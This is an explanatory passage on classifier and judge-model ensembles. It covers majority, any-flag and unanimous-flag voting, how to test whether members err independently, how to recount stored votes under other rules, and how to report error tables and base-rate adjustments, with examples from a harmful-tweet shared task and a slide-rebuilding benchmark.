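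For each task, nine classifiers vote and the label with the most votes wins. They form three groups of three. Members of a group share a language model, a training method and a set of classes, and differ only in which parts of the training data were used to train them. The groups differ in at least the language model or the training method. One method trains the model to write the label as text, and the other adds a small classification layer that takes the model's internal state as input. Some groups are trained on all four tasks, some on one task, and some only on the rare harmful classes.

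The system came first on all four tasks. Its nine members agreed far less on attacks on the democratic order than on calls to action, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.142 against 0.825, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Steigerwald and colleagues call low agreement "a marker of a well-composed ensemble, not a proof".

That caution is justified because the organisers withheld the labels of the test tweets, so the team could measure how often members disagreed but not how often they were wrong together. Much of the disagreement on the democratic-order task also comes from the design. One of the three groups trained only on the rare classes and can never predict "nothing", the correct label for 87% of the training tweets. It will therefore disagree with the other groups on most tweets, however accurate or independent it is.

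Disagreement of this kind can also reduce performance. An earlier entry on the same task used a smaller model for the rare-class group. It scored 64.4 on macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, while the winning entry scored 71.6. On violent content, the three entries with a rare-class group scored between 50.4 and 51.1, while the winner, which had no such group, scored 54.8. The researchers trained each model once and ran no significance tests, so small differences between entries may be due to chance.

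The team had the data for a better test of independence. The training tweets were labelled, and in cross-validation every group voted on each tweet using a model that had not trained on it. Comparing those votes with the labels would give a two-by-two table of errors for every pair of groups. When choosing groups, the team instead favoured those whose scores on five portions of the training data were weakly correlated, but five scores per group are weak evidence of whether two groups err on the same tweets.

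### Recounting stored votes

Once an operator has stored every member's verdict, they can compare disagreement policies without calling the models again. A short program can apply each policy to the same verdicts, so any difference between the results comes from the policies alone.

*PPTBench* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) compares three voting rules on a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild scientific diagrams as editable slides. One judge model examines each slide in three separate rounds, and the benchmark accepts a slide if it passes at least two. For 2,500 slides made by GPT-6 Astra, the researchers also counted the recorded votes under two other rules. If a failed round counts as a flag, the three rules correspond to the flag-counting rules.

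| Passes needed | Equivalent flag rule | Slides accepted | Difference from majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | unanimous-flag | 1,903 | 97 more |
| 2 of 3 | majority | 1,806 | none |
| 3 of 3 | any-flag | 1,645 | 161 fewer |

The votes split on 258 slides, or about 10%. Accepting a slide on one pass admitted 97 of these that the majority had rejected, and requiring all three passes rejected the other 161, which the majority had accepted. Wang and colleagues did not test abstaining on every split, but by these counts it would accept 1,645 slides, reject 597 and send 258 to review, for a coverage of 89.7%.

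A recount can also show whether a conclusion depends on the rule. The agent's "high" reasoning setting scored best under all three rules, but its lead over the next setting fell from 4.7 points under the majority rule to 1.4 when all three rounds had to pass. The "medium" setting beat the "max" setting when one pass was enough but lost under the other two rules.

The 2,500 slides have no human labels, so these numbers show how much the rules differ but not which is most accurate. On a separate set of 200 human-labelled slides, the judge's majority verdict rejected 15 of the 68 that most raters passed and accepted 12 of the 132 that most raters rejected. Applying each rule to the individual rounds on those slides would give its false positives and misses, though only for one judge answering three times rather than for three separate members.

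Recounting logged votes under a different rule is valid only if every member judged every item and no member affected another's verdict. A cascade, for example, doesn't send every item to its second stage, so its log lacks votes that an any-flag rule would need. If one member rewrites a prompt before the next one reads it, removing the first could change the second's verdict. Testing an averaging rule also requires each member's scores. An operator who tries many rules and keeps the best should confirm its error rates on items not used to choose it.

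### What an evaluation should report

For two members, most of the necessary information fits in one table. This one uses the worked example.

| | 400 harmful items | 400 harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by A | 80 | 20 |
| Errors by B | 60 | 32 |
| Joint errors | 30 | 4 |
| Joint errors expected under independence | 12 | 1.6 |
| Split votes | 80 | 44 |
| Any-flag rule | 30 misses | 48 false positives |
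| Unanimous-flag rule | 110 misses | 4 false positives |
| Abstain on splits | 30 misses, 80 abstentions | 4 false positives, 44 abstentions |

Evaluators should also report where the items came from, who or what labelled them, and how many are variations on the same template. They should count invalid or missing verdicts separately.

The results for each class also need to be converted to the base rate of real traffic, because half of the items in this test are harmful. On the test, the any-flag rule catches 80 more harmful items than the unanimous-flag rule and blocks 44 more harmless ones. In 10,000 items with a base rate of 1%, it would catch 20 more harmful items and block 1,089 more harmless ones, or about 54 harmless items for each additional harmful one. Abstaining on splits would send about 1,109 items to review.

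Pairwise tables are not enough for larger ensembles, but an evaluation can report how many items received each pattern of votes. Three members that return only "flag" or "no flag" can produce eight patterns, so eight counts for each class are enough to calculate every error rate, every φ and the result of every flag-counting rule.
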